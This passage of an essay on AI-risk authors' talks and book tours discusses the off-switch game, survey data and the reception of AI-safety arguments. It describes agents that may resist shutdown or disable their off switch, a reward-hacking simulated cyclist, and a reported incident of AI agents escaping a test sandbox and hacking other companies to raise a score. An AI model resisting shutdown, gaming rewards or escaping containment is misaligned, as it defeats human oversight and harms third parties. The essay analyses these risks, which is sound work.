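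*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises that formula, and the original paper's assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, as usually unrealistic. Its more general model allows any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and the robot's decision depends on five statistics. The robot still compares its own judgement with the human's.

Russell wants the machine to learn people's preferences, which creates another difficulty. As the machine becomes surer that an action is good, it gains less by waiting. At 99 percent, with a perfect human, the gain is only 0.1, which a small delay or a slightly fallible human could cancel. Russell can reply that people's preferences are too complicated for a machine ever to learn completely. This helps, but the machine can be very sure, perhaps wrongly, about the action it is considering without knowing everything about people.

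The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, extend the model to such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025). *The Oversight Game* (2025) sums up their finding that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. If the robot really is better informed, it may serve the human better by going ahead. But she can't easily tell such a robot from an overconfident one, for which an off switch is most useful.

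The robot doesn't necessarily have to learn from the switch. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the original paper already acknowledged that a robot with another source of the same information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and only then decide. If the human is right 90 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5. A robot that could find out for certain some other way would get 6, and it wouldn't need the human to have a switch.

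In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions the model's assumptions about learning. Neth argues that an AI might not value learning, and that even one that did might not learn people's actual preferences. The first possibility matters because the result about free information assumes a particular kind of decision-maker. An AI that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for example, may sometimes prefer not to learn more.

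The most serious objection is that the robot in the game already wants what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to try to do what is best for people is a difficult open problem. Russell's proposal makes the task easier because designers would not have to list everything people care about, but they would still have to make the machine care about people's preferences. Bostrom and Soares had both argued that understanding those preferences isn't enough. Training language models on people's ratings is a step in Russell's direction, but developers often turn the ratings into a score for the model to raise, which brings back a fixed objective.

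The game also has only one human, so it doesn't determine who should control the switch when an action is worth +10 to one person and −10 to another. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the case of one machine and one human was relatively straightforward and that more people brought in "all kinds of complications". His remark to Goldman Sachs about the ruler of the universe concerned the same problem.

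Despite these objections, doubt about its goal gives a robot a reason to defer that it would otherwise lack, and the model shows clearly where that reason comes from. But such doubt doesn't guarantee that people will keep control of a machine much more capable than they are, which is the case that worries Russell most.

### Messages for researchers and the public

Russell came closer than the earlier authors to saying he had different messages for different people. "I'm addressing multiple audiences," he told the Future of Life Institute when the interviewer asked for the book's core message. He wanted AI researchers to accept that the first phase of their field should perhaps end, and to start building machines differently.

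He wanted the general public, including people interested in policy, to understand what AI is, so that they would stop thinking of it as "magic juice that triples the value of your startup company". He also wanted them to see that fixed objectives were already doing damage. His example was social media, where programs choose posts to maximise clicks. Russell says that these programs don't just show people what they like. They also gradually change people's preferences, because people with extreme views click more predictably. (He presented this as established, but it is a disputed claim about how such systems behave.)

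This is good evidence that he intended to vary the emphasis. It is weaker evidence of tailoring, because both messages depend on the same criticism of the standard model, and he gave both in one public interview. He could easily have given both to Google's engineers, some of whom worked on recommendation systems.

His public talks also suggest a standard presentation. UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2018) advertised a guest lecture to a class on the scientific principles of life. Its abstract opens with a brief survey of developments in AI, some "enormously positive" and others less so. The abstract in UCSB's *2021 Responsible Machine Learning Summit* (2021) opens in almost the same words. He also gave talks titled *How Not to Destroy the World with AI* at two AI research conferences, one in New York and one in Europe, about six months apart.

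Technical examples would not reliably show that Russell had adapted a talk for engineers. He discussed loss functions with the Carnegie Council, whose podcast is about global ethics, and explained why self-driving cars needed to be so reliable. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years drives for about 100 million seconds and could make a serious mistake in any of them, so a car that makes one every million seconds is not nearly reliable enough.

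The missing questions from company audiences are harder to replace. CHAI reports that more than 700 people attended Russell's Turing Lecture in May 2020 and that he later wrote answers to many of their questions. He also answered readers' questions on Reddit in December 2019, as the notice *Stuart Russell will have an AMA on Reddit* had advertised. Both show that he was willing to take public questions, but neither audience is a substitute for a company's engineers.

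### A textbook author on his own textbook

Engineers couldn't dismiss Russell as an outsider to AI, as they could Bostrom, a philosopher, and Tegmark, a physicist. According to the biography on ECAI 2020's *Stuart Russell*, more than 1,400 universities in 128 countries used his textbook with Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The interviewer Lex Fridman introduced him as co-author of the book that had brought Fridman "and millions of other people" to AI.

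Russell was also asking engineers to give up part of what his own textbook had taught them. The off-switch paper cites Russell and Norvig for the classical picture of a rational agent, which it tries to generalise. Russell's part in teaching that picture probably makes his request easier to accept, because he says "we" when he describes the mistake and doesn't treat the people who made it as villains, something Bostrom had worried would happen.

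Russell changed his mind slowly. The first edition of his textbook, in the mid-1990s, had a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which he later described as "a little equivocal". It said that people might lose control or enjoy a golden age, and encouraged optimism. The 2010 edition gave more space to people who worried about losing control, including Yudkowsky. Russell said he did not come to think the whole field had been set up wrongly until around 2013. By 2021, slides for an AI course at UC Berkeley covered the standard model and the King Midas problem.

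Russell's expertise is a good reason to believe him about how engineers build AI systems and what those systems can't yet do, but a weaker reason to accept his solution. He told the Carnegie Council in 2020 that he had "not heard any pushback that holds together", although the 2017 analysis had already criticised the model's assumptions and his own paper had described cases where the robot wouldn't defer. An audience that had learned the subject from his book might have been slow to point this out.

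Russell told the Future of Life Institute that a ban on intelligent machines didn't seem plausible because the benefits of AI were so large, though a big enough catastrophe might change people's minds. But he wanted regulation, which he said the software industry had almost entirely escaped. He suggested that AI systems should have to pass safety checks before anyone put them on the internet, much as software must before it enters an app store, and that the law should forbid them to impersonate people.

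His main request had a practical difficulty, which he acknowledged to the Carnegie Council. He said people could reasonably answer that they would have to keep using the old methods until the new ones existed. Until then, an engineer who agreed with everything he said would still have had to build products with fixed objectives. He thought researchers like him should build the new methods for each area where people needed them, starting with machine learning.

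## Book tours of 2020 to 2026

Toby Ord published *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* on 3 March 2020, just before the coronavirus pandemic closed most of the places where he could have promoted it. Ord is a moral philosopher who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute. One of the dangers in his book was a pandemic, and on SSC Podcast (2020) a reviewer called him a true prophet, "unfortunately for him", and said he couldn't go on tour.

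The University of Oxford listed a talk by Toby Ord at St John's College on 10 March. After that, his audiences were mostly online. *Toby Ord on “The Precipice”* advertised a virtual discussion at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

It is unclear whether Google, Microsoft or any other technology company hosted him. The pandemic would explain the lack of an office visit, but a company could have arranged a video call as easily as the Nuclear Threat Initiative did.

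### Ord's one in six

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a collapse or a tyranny from which people never recovered. According to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he put the chance of one this century at 1 in 6. His book divides the total roughly as follows:

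| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

If the risks are independent, they combine to about 18 percent, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Without AI the total would be about 9 percent, so AI accounts for roughly half. These are Ord's careful guesses, and he warns that they could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If only the AI figure is wrong by that much, the total could be anywhere from 12 to 36 percent.

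Talks about *The Precipice* did not necessarily focus on AI. 80,000 Hours' *#72*, an interview of more than three hours from the week of publication, spends about 10 minutes on AI and almost 20 on climate change, although Ord thinks AI is about a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. The Nuclear Threat Initiative introduced the book with the first atomic test, and Axios introduced it with COVID-19. The hosts clearly chose what to emphasise, and a technology company would probably have chosen AI without Ord having to change anything.

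### Brian Christian and The Alignment Problem

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* came out in October 2020, when offices were still closed. Christian is a writer with degrees in philosophy, computer science and poetry. A biography from the University of Chicago's computer science department lists lectures at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, without dates. He had already written two books about computers and people, so all of those lectures may have been for them. His own list of public appearances ends in June 2018, so it doesn't show whether he spoke at any of the companies after *The Alignment Problem* came out.

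Soon after publishing *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian discussed it on the AI Podcast of NVIDIA, which makes the chips that many developers use to train AI systems. The host, Noah Kravitz, interviewed him for a public audience, so the episode doesn't show what NVIDIA's engineers thought of the argument.

Christian's main claim is that the gap between what people want and what a machine does is already causing harm, and that today's harms have a lot in common with the future ones that worry Bostrom and Russell. One of his cases is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60 percent of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those labelled low-risk. The labels therefore mean the same thing in both groups. But the program labels 50 people high-risk in the first group and 25 in the second:

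| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 20 | 10 |
| Share wrongly labelled | 33% | 14% |

People in the first group who don't go on to reoffend get the wrong label more than twice as often as those in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't make the labels equally reliable and the false alarms equally common. Even with more data, somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

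He also describes failures in *reward shaping*, the practice of giving a learning program small rewards along the way because the final goal is too hard to reach by luck. Researchers training a simulated cyclist rewarded it for riding towards a destination but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. If riding ten metres towards the destination earns 10 points and riding ten metres away loses none, the cyclist can keep earning 10 points a lap without ever arriving.

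Russell and two colleagues had published a fix in 1999. They gave every position a value, Φ, and made the bonus depend on the change in value:

bonus = γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Here γ is how much the program values a reward one step later compared with a reward now. If γ is 1, the cyclist gains 10 points on the way out and loses them on the way back, so a lap earns nothing. They proved that bonuses of this form don't change which behaviour is best. The cyclist was a program that somebody ran, unlike Soares's broom, so it is better evidence that such mistakes happen. It is also more reassuring, because the researchers noticed the circles and nobody got hurt.

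NVIDIA's summary advertised a less technical version of the book than the one discussed in the longest comparison recording, Wiblin and Harris (2021), *#92*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The summary mentions biased data, medical diagnosis and parole. The episode's headings go from agency and shaping to curiosity, imitation, inference and uncertainty, which are subjects from the book's later, more technical chapters, and nearly 20 minutes are spent on curiosity alone. This is poor evidence that Christian himself adapted the argument, because an interviewer chose the episode's subjects and a short summary leaves out most of any conversation.

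### Question sessions online

When events moved online, people could write their questions in advance and word them more precisely than would be easy at a microphone with a queue behind them. In *AMA Toby Ord, author of The Precipice*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, readers posted questions for Ord to answer by video during an online conference. One asked at what probability *p* he would prefer a particular gamble to extinction, and another praised someone for making a question precise.

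A reader of *AMA Toby Ord, author of The Precipice* complained about the timing, since few people had finished the book and Russell had waited two months after publication before taking questions. The reader was told that Ord would hold a written session later in the year. Company talks have the same problem, because employees often meet the author before reading the book, but an online session is easier to repeat.

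Christian's online launch kept more of the old format. According to CHAI's *Watch the Book Launch of The Alignment Problem* (2020), Russell introduced him on 21 October, and the journalist Nora Young interviewed him and then moderated the audience's questions. The organisers also tried to replace the conversations that usually follow a talk with a virtual space where, according to Bay Area Science (2020), people could "walk" in and out of conversations and meet researchers and journalists. For an online Commonwealth Club event that month, Marin Arts (2020) told buyers that books would be posted to American addresses only.

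These sessions were free and open to people who could not have got into Google's headquarters, which makes them less useful for learning what technology workers think. At Google, Battelle could ask everyone in his signing queue how long they had worked there, and the audience could see that Bostrom's first questioner was Ray Kurzweil. A moderator reading out a typed question may not know who sent it. This evidence comes only from public events, however, and a company holding a video call for its own staff would have known who was on it.

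### Bostrom's solved world

By 2024 authors could visit offices again, and Bostrom had a new book, *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*. He had earlier warned about superintelligence. Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build it safely and use it well, and asks how they would then spend their time.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways machines could make people unnecessary. In the milder one, machines do all the paid work, and people have more time for exercise, gardening and their children. In the more extreme one, which he calls deep redundancy, people have no practical reason to do those things either. A drug keeps them fit, and a machine is better at raising their children. Human effort is no longer useful for anything, a condition he calls *post-instrumental*.

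He answers that a lot would survive. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could invent purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also depend on other people, such as singing at the wedding of a friend who wants you rather than a better singer.

People walk up Snowdon even though a railway runs to the top, and they don't seem to find it pointless. This counts against the objection a critic may raise that invented purposes are hollow because nothing is at stake. The harder case is somebody whose life had meaning because others needed them, such as a doctor or a parent. Games don't replace being needed. A drug could make the doctor stop minding the loss, but many people would find that worse than the original problem.

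This would have been an easier talk for a technology company to host than Bostrom's 2014 talk, because it assumes that the engineers succeed. Bostrom's page for the book lists no events, so it doesn't show whether a company invited him.

AI laboratories do invite outsiders to discuss this subject. In July 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen spoke at Google DeepMind in London about what would give life meaning after very powerful AI. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, says it was his third talk there and the first to so many philosophers. He accepts that such AI may come but doubts that AGI is a well-defined point, since he thinks capability increases along a continuum. Cowen posted the transcript on his own website. Otherwise, people outside DeepMind might not know about the talk, and the same could be true of a visit by Bostrom, Ord or Christian.

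### The tour of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares began promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before its publication on 16 September 2025. On the book's website, they offered two online sessions to people who sent proof that they had ordered it (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025).

| Date | Place | Speakers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2025 | Online, for buyers | Soares and the writer Tim Urban | Conversation and questions |
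| 4 September 2025 | Online, for buyers | Yudkowsky and Soares | Questions |
| Date not given | Mox, San Francisco | Soares | Dinner, then questions |
| 11 March 2026 | Harvard Science Center | Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin | Conversation |

Mox's *Q&A with Nate Soares, co-author of 'If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies'* lists 46 attendees for the San Francisco event and states that Yudkowsky would not be there. Entry was free, and dinner cost $28, or $48 with a book. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) announced a standalone one-hour event at 6 p.m., almost six months after the book's publication.

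This partial list doesn't show whether Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta invited the authors, heard them in private or turned them down. Some employees of those companies could easily have attended the San Francisco event, which was open to anyone.

Three of the four stops were mainly for questions, and the fourth was a conversation. In earlier years, one prepared lecture by Bostrom or Soares could be compared with another. On this tour other people chose many of the subjects, so a difference between two events would be weak evidence of tailoring. The publicity was not tailored, since Harvard and Mox both reused the publisher's text. The buyers were also an unusual audience, because they had paid for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and, on 4 September, most of them can't have read it yet.

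### The argument for stopping

The book's thesis is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They don't claim that every possible superintelligence would be deadly, so a person could accept the thesis and still think that a much better science of AI would make one safe.

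Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from the worry about gradient descent that Soares had raised at Google. They expect training to give a sufficiently capable system goals of its own that nobody chose, and they expect those goals to bring it into conflict with people. They say that people would lose and that "the contest wouldn't even be close".

The book also tells a story about a fictional AI system that escapes and kills everyone. Finding a step of the story implausible doesn't refute much, because a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. But the comparison works only if the machine's advantage is that large, and a chess player doesn't have to build laboratories or supply factories. The argument also assumes that the AI's strange goals would survive everything developers do to find and remove them. Yudkowsky and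 Soares, like Bostrom, think developers get only one real attempt, and the possibility of many clumsy early failures is as much of a problem for their argument as for his.

The book's proposals follow from the word "anyone" in its title. It calls for an international ban, with monitoring of advanced chips above a very low limit (it suggests eight of the best ones from 2024), a halt to research that would make powerful AI cheaper, and enforcement by military force as a last resort. One company stopping by itself would not be enough. If five companies could each build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is about 59 percent. If one of them definitely stopped, that chance would rise only to 66 percent. The real effect could be larger, since a leading company that gave up might change its rivals' minds, or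 smaller, since its best researchers might join those rivals.

### From helping to stopping

MIRI had posted the transcript of Soares's Google talk on 12 April 2017, a little over eight years before the book. In the talk, he invited programmers to work on small versions of the alignment problem. An engineer could accept that invitation and keep their job, which is much harder with a request to stop because the request may apply to the engineer's own work.

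The talk and the book make mostly the same argument. The book again uses space probes and computer security to show why alignment is hard, though a nuclear reactor replaces the rocket. Soares had told the engineers that the problem didn't mean they were "screwed", and the book's website says the situation is "not hopeless". The main difference is who is supposed to act. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to rally "key decision-makers and regular people", and they don't mention engineers.

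The Google talk had been almost entirely about the technical problem. In January 2024 MIRI, whose president was by then Soares, announced that it would put policy and public communication first because alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough. According to the website, the race between companies and countries had intensified since 2023, when hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a letter about the risk of extinction. The prediction there is also based partly on "institutional conduct", meaning how the organisations building AI behave.

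This makes the two requests more consistent than they look. Recruiting engineers makes sense if safety research can still win the race that Tegmark described, but if it can't, the only remaining choice is to find more time. Soares could have changed his view of the schedule without changing any of his views about the problem. Anyone who is more optimistic than Soares about the research, or who thinks dangerous AI is further away, therefore has a good reason to prefer his earlier advice.

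### Whether an uncompromising message persuades the industry

In 2014, Bostrom worried that AI developers who felt like villains would band together and deny the risk. A demand to shut down their work seems quite likely to have that effect. It also leaves a sympathetic engineer with little to do except resign or campaign, whereas Russell, and Soares earlier in his career, offered technical work. And an engineer who puts the risk at 10 percent, as Ord did, may hear "everyone dies", decide that the authors are exaggerating, and ignore the parts they would have agreed with.

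People judge how serious a danger is partly by what the speaker asks for. Someone who says that a technology will probably kill everyone and then recommends a reading list sounds insincere. The case for a strong demand also depends on the strength of the claim. If the risk is 10 percent, an engineer can answer that curing diseases is worth the gamble. That answer fails if death is nearly certain, because nobody would be left to cure. Yudkowsky and Soares also insist that they are not exaggerating for effect, and if they believe that, they can hardly choose a milder conclusion to win over an audience at Google.

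The endorsements on the book's website are the closest thing to a test of how its message was received. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive of OpenAI for only a few days, said that the authors show why the current path is "extremely dangerous", so the message didn't repel everybody who had worked in the industry. Tegmark, who in 2017 had called slowing technology unrealistic, called the book "the most important book of the decade". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but said this might be "a failure of imagination on my part", and he still thought the proposals deserved serious consideration.

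Shanahan's response counts against the fear that anyone who rejects the title will reject everything else. But a moderate book might have drawn the same response from him, and publishers don't print the reactions of readers who hated the book.

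## What the recordings show about the employees who listened

The questions that employees ask on camera are weak evidence of what a company's staff thought, although they may look like a fairer sample of opinion than the endorsements on a book's website because no publisher picked them. Attendance was voluntary, so engineers who found the subject silly could skip the talk, as could those who had already read the book and agreed with it. Those who came didn't necessarily work on AI, or even write software. Only a handful of people speak, and most of them are unknown to viewers. Ray Kurzweil, who questioned Bostrom, is an exception because he was already famous.

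A poll at Soares's Harvard event in March 2026 shows how unusual a self-selected audience can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was around 50 percent. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Some of the gap may come from wording, because the Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and some may come from advances in AI between the two polls. But people who attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are presumably not a representative sample. A lunchtime talk in one's own office probably attracts a more mixed crowd, though nobody seems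 to have polled one.

### An invented room of 200

Even if an audience did represent the company, the questioners might not represent the audience. Here is an invented example. Suppose 200 employees attend a talk and 60 of them are sceptical of the speaker's argument. The sceptics are keener to speak, so 8 percent of them ask a question, compared with 2 percent of the other 140:

- Sceptics: 60 × 0.08 = 4.8 expected questioners
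- Everyone else: 140 × 0.02 = 2.8 expected questioners

Sceptics are 30 percent of the room but about 63 percent of the expected questioners (4.8 out of 7.6). A viewer of the video would probably conclude that the engineers had rejected the argument. If the rates at which sceptics and everyone else ask questions were swapped, sceptics would be only about 10 percent of the questioners, and the same room would seem full of admirers. A viewer would need to know both rates to correct for this, and a recording doesn't show either.

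The small number of questioners makes this problem worse. Even if sceptics were no more likely than other employees to ask questions, at least half of a group of eight questioners would be sceptics about one time in five by chance.

People who ask sceptical questions don't always disagree with the speaker. Kestin interviewed Soares at Harvard and raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. An engineer who agrees with a speaker might likewise raise the objection that worries them most, to hear how the speaker answers it.

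### What AI researchers say in surveys

Bostrom polled experts to find out what they thought, rather than relying on audiences. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that some people were worried about superintelligence while others dismissed it as science fiction, so they wanted to see how expert opinion was distributed. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since done this on a much larger scale. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys. The last column below gives the year by which the typical respondent thought there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

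| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts doesn't wait for volunteers to raise their hands. For the 2023 survey it tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15 percent. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention danger, and the project paid people about $50 to take part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a similar survey by another team got a response rate of 4 percent. (In the invented room, slightly fewer than 4 percent of the audience asked a question.)

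Because 85 percent of the researchers didn't reply in 2023, worried researchers may still have been overrepresented among those who did. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if people who put the risk at 10 percent or more, roughly 40 percent of respondents, had been three times as likely as others to respond. Their true share would then be about 18 percent. That would be a big correction, but it would still leave thousands of worried researchers if the field is as large as the mailing list suggests. Christiano also thought a threefold difference was implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI.

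AI Impacts offers a better answer by looking at respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They can hardly have taken part because they were worried about AI, yet their median was also 5 percent. Other kinds of bias are possible, but enthusiasts are unlikely to explain the median.

The latest survey took place in December 2024, but the results didn't come out until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got a 10 percent response. The median risk on the general question doubled from 5 to 10 percent, which probably overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

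A median also hides wide disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 percent. The wording of a question also affects the answers, at least for dates. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the year by which researchers saw an even chance of it moved from 2042 to 2098. The project couldn't fully explain the difference, and it says there is little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. The surveys are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen, but their beliefs are what matter here.

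The 2024 survey also shows that accepting the risk is different from wanting to slow down. In it, 34 percent of respondents were most optimistic about a future with faster AI progress, 29 percent about one with the current pace, and 34 percent about one with slower progress. But 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. If engineers at technology companies have similar views, they would be much more receptive to the request Soares made at Google in 2017 than to the one he made in 2025.

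That condition is doubtful. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences it draws on. Other expert panels also include very few of them. Only nine of the 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they worked at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models. The website Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40 percent of them wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, and the poll covered published AI researchers in general, not just those at the leading companies. No published survey seems to have put these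 questions to a random sample of the staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a group of employees from those companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later there were more than 1,200, and a few days after that Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324.

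The letter is better evidence than a question session because the signatories work at AI companies and agreed to a particular text. But like a question session, it doesn't show what everyone else thought. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been on holiday or never seen the letter. The number of people who could have signed is also unknown. If it was 10,000 on the first day, about 11 percent signed, and if it was 50,000, about 2 percent did.

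Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed the letter, so it wasn't a rebellion. Employees risk less by signing something their boss has signed, and might even feel they ought to. The request was also conditional. A person could support having brakes without wanting anyone to use them yet, so the letter doesn't mean that more than a thousand employees had accepted the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

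There is no evidence that Bostrom's visit in 2014 led to the letter Google employees signed in 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed when he spoke. A more recent event is a likelier influence. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The letter appeared a week later. Its organisers may well have begun work before the disclosure, so the timing doesn't prove that the incident caused the letter, but the incident must have made signatures easier to collect.

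### Douglas Hofstadter's meeting with Google's AI researchers

In May 2014, four months before Bostrom's talk, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, music and mathematics, met about 20 engineers from Google's AI teams in Mountain View. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently left Microsoft to help lead Google's work on machine intelligence, organised the meeting. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former doctoral student, attended and described the meeting, including the engineers who listened, in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She told the story again to the physicist Sean Carroll in a podcast interview, *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*.

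Several of the engineers introduced themselves by saying that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them to AI when they were young. Hofstadter then told them he was terrified of what they were doing.

Hofstadter worried that machines might overtake people and leave his children's generation behind as relics, but unlike Bostrom, he was mainly afraid that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be too easy to produce. The composer David Cope had written a program that imitated the styles of great composers using fairly simple pattern matching. At the Eastman School of Music, Hofstadter had a pianist play one of its imitations of Chopin and a little-known piece by Chopin, and many of the music faculty guessed wrong about which was which. If such a simple program could do that, Hofstadter thought, then what he valued most in people might be no more than a "bag of tricks".

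Alignment wouldn't help with this. A machine that did exactly what its designers intended and wrote wonderful mazurkas would be Hofstadter's nightmare.

Mitchell remembers the audience seeming mystified and embarrassed. She told Carroll that the engineers sat with their "mouths agape" and then quizzed Hofstadter. She thought the prospect of human-level AI was neither frightening nor new to them, and several expected it within about 30 years. Their confidence surprised her as much as his terror did.

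Mitchell's account tells us more about the audience than a video that mostly shows the stage, because she reports who was in the room, how they reacted and what they expected, but it is one person's memory. She notes that Hofstadter's words come from an interview she did with him after the meeting, though she says they capture what he told the group. She thought human-level AI was very far off, which may be partly why the engineers struck her as "glib". The 20 people, whom Google had hired to build AI, are no more typical of its workforce than a self-selected lunchtime audience, though they are much closer to the people a worried author would want to reach.

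### Whether a talk changed anyone's work

No engineer seems to have said publicly that a company visit by Bostrom, Soares, Tegmark or Russell changed what they worked on. The Hofstadter meeting most clearly influenced Mitchell, a visitor. She told Carroll that it gave her the idea of finding out the real state of AI, which became the subject of her book.

The engineers in that room said the author's book had led them, years before his visit, to enter the field that he now wished would slow down.

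More generally, it is hard to credit a talk with changing someone's mind, because many people who attend also buy the book or have already read it. If they change jobs six months later, either could be the reason. The host has usually read the book first and arranged the talk because of it. Soares left Google to work on AI safety, but he credited arguments he had come across around 2012, before any of these visits. A better test would compare employees who attended a talk with colleagues who had planned to go but missed it because of a meeting. Even that comparison would be messy at Google, where those colleagues could watch the recording.

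Kestin and Soares separated the two more cleanly by polling the Harvard audience twice, just before and just after the event, when nobody had time to read the book in between. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both polls. After the event 29 of them gave a higher risk, 6 gave a lower one and 54 hadn't moved. The median went from around 50 to around 70 percent, but the answers came in wide bands, so the median could hardly move by less. The mean rose by about 6 points. The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject:

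| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher risk afterwards | Gave a lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The expert row is two people out of ten, so it shows very little by itself. The rest of the pattern is plausible, since a newcomer has more to learn in an hour than someone who has heard the arguments before. If the pattern holds at technology companies, a talk to Google's engineers in 2014 was more likely to change minds than the same talk would be at an AI company today.

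The poll results call for caution, partly because one of the two people who ran the study was the speaker. People who have just heard a man argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The poll also measured responses to the whole evening, which included a 13-minute talk and 35 minutes of conversation with counterarguments. Changing an answer on a phone from "roughly a coin flip" to "more likely than not" is a much smaller step than asking one's manager for a different project. Nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week.

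### Access or display

People who have accepted such invitations tend to see them as access to the people building AI. Bostrom hoped AI developers and safety researchers would form a single community, which can't happen if they never meet. Soares used his visit to invite programmers to work on alignment. The Hofstadter meeting is the strongest evidence for this view. A senior figure in Google's AI work put a frightened critic in front of 20 people doing that work, an audience that no bookshop event could have assembled.

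The less flattering view is that the companies looked open-minded and carried on as before. Hofstadter told the engineers that people were "rushing ahead blindly". Yudkowsky and Soares later cited the conduct of AI companies as one reason to expect disaster, and Soares had spoken to Google's engineers himself. None of the three called a speaker series a publicity exercise, but a sceptic could easily argue that from what they said. Hosting a critic takes a room and an hour of some employees' time, it commits nobody to anything, and the company puts the video on its own channel.

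The display theory looks weak as an explanation for the invitations. Volunteers ran Google's series and chose many of the guests because they liked their books. The Hofstadter meeting took place in a private conference room, with no outside audience for Google to impress. A company can still benefit from a display it didn't plan.

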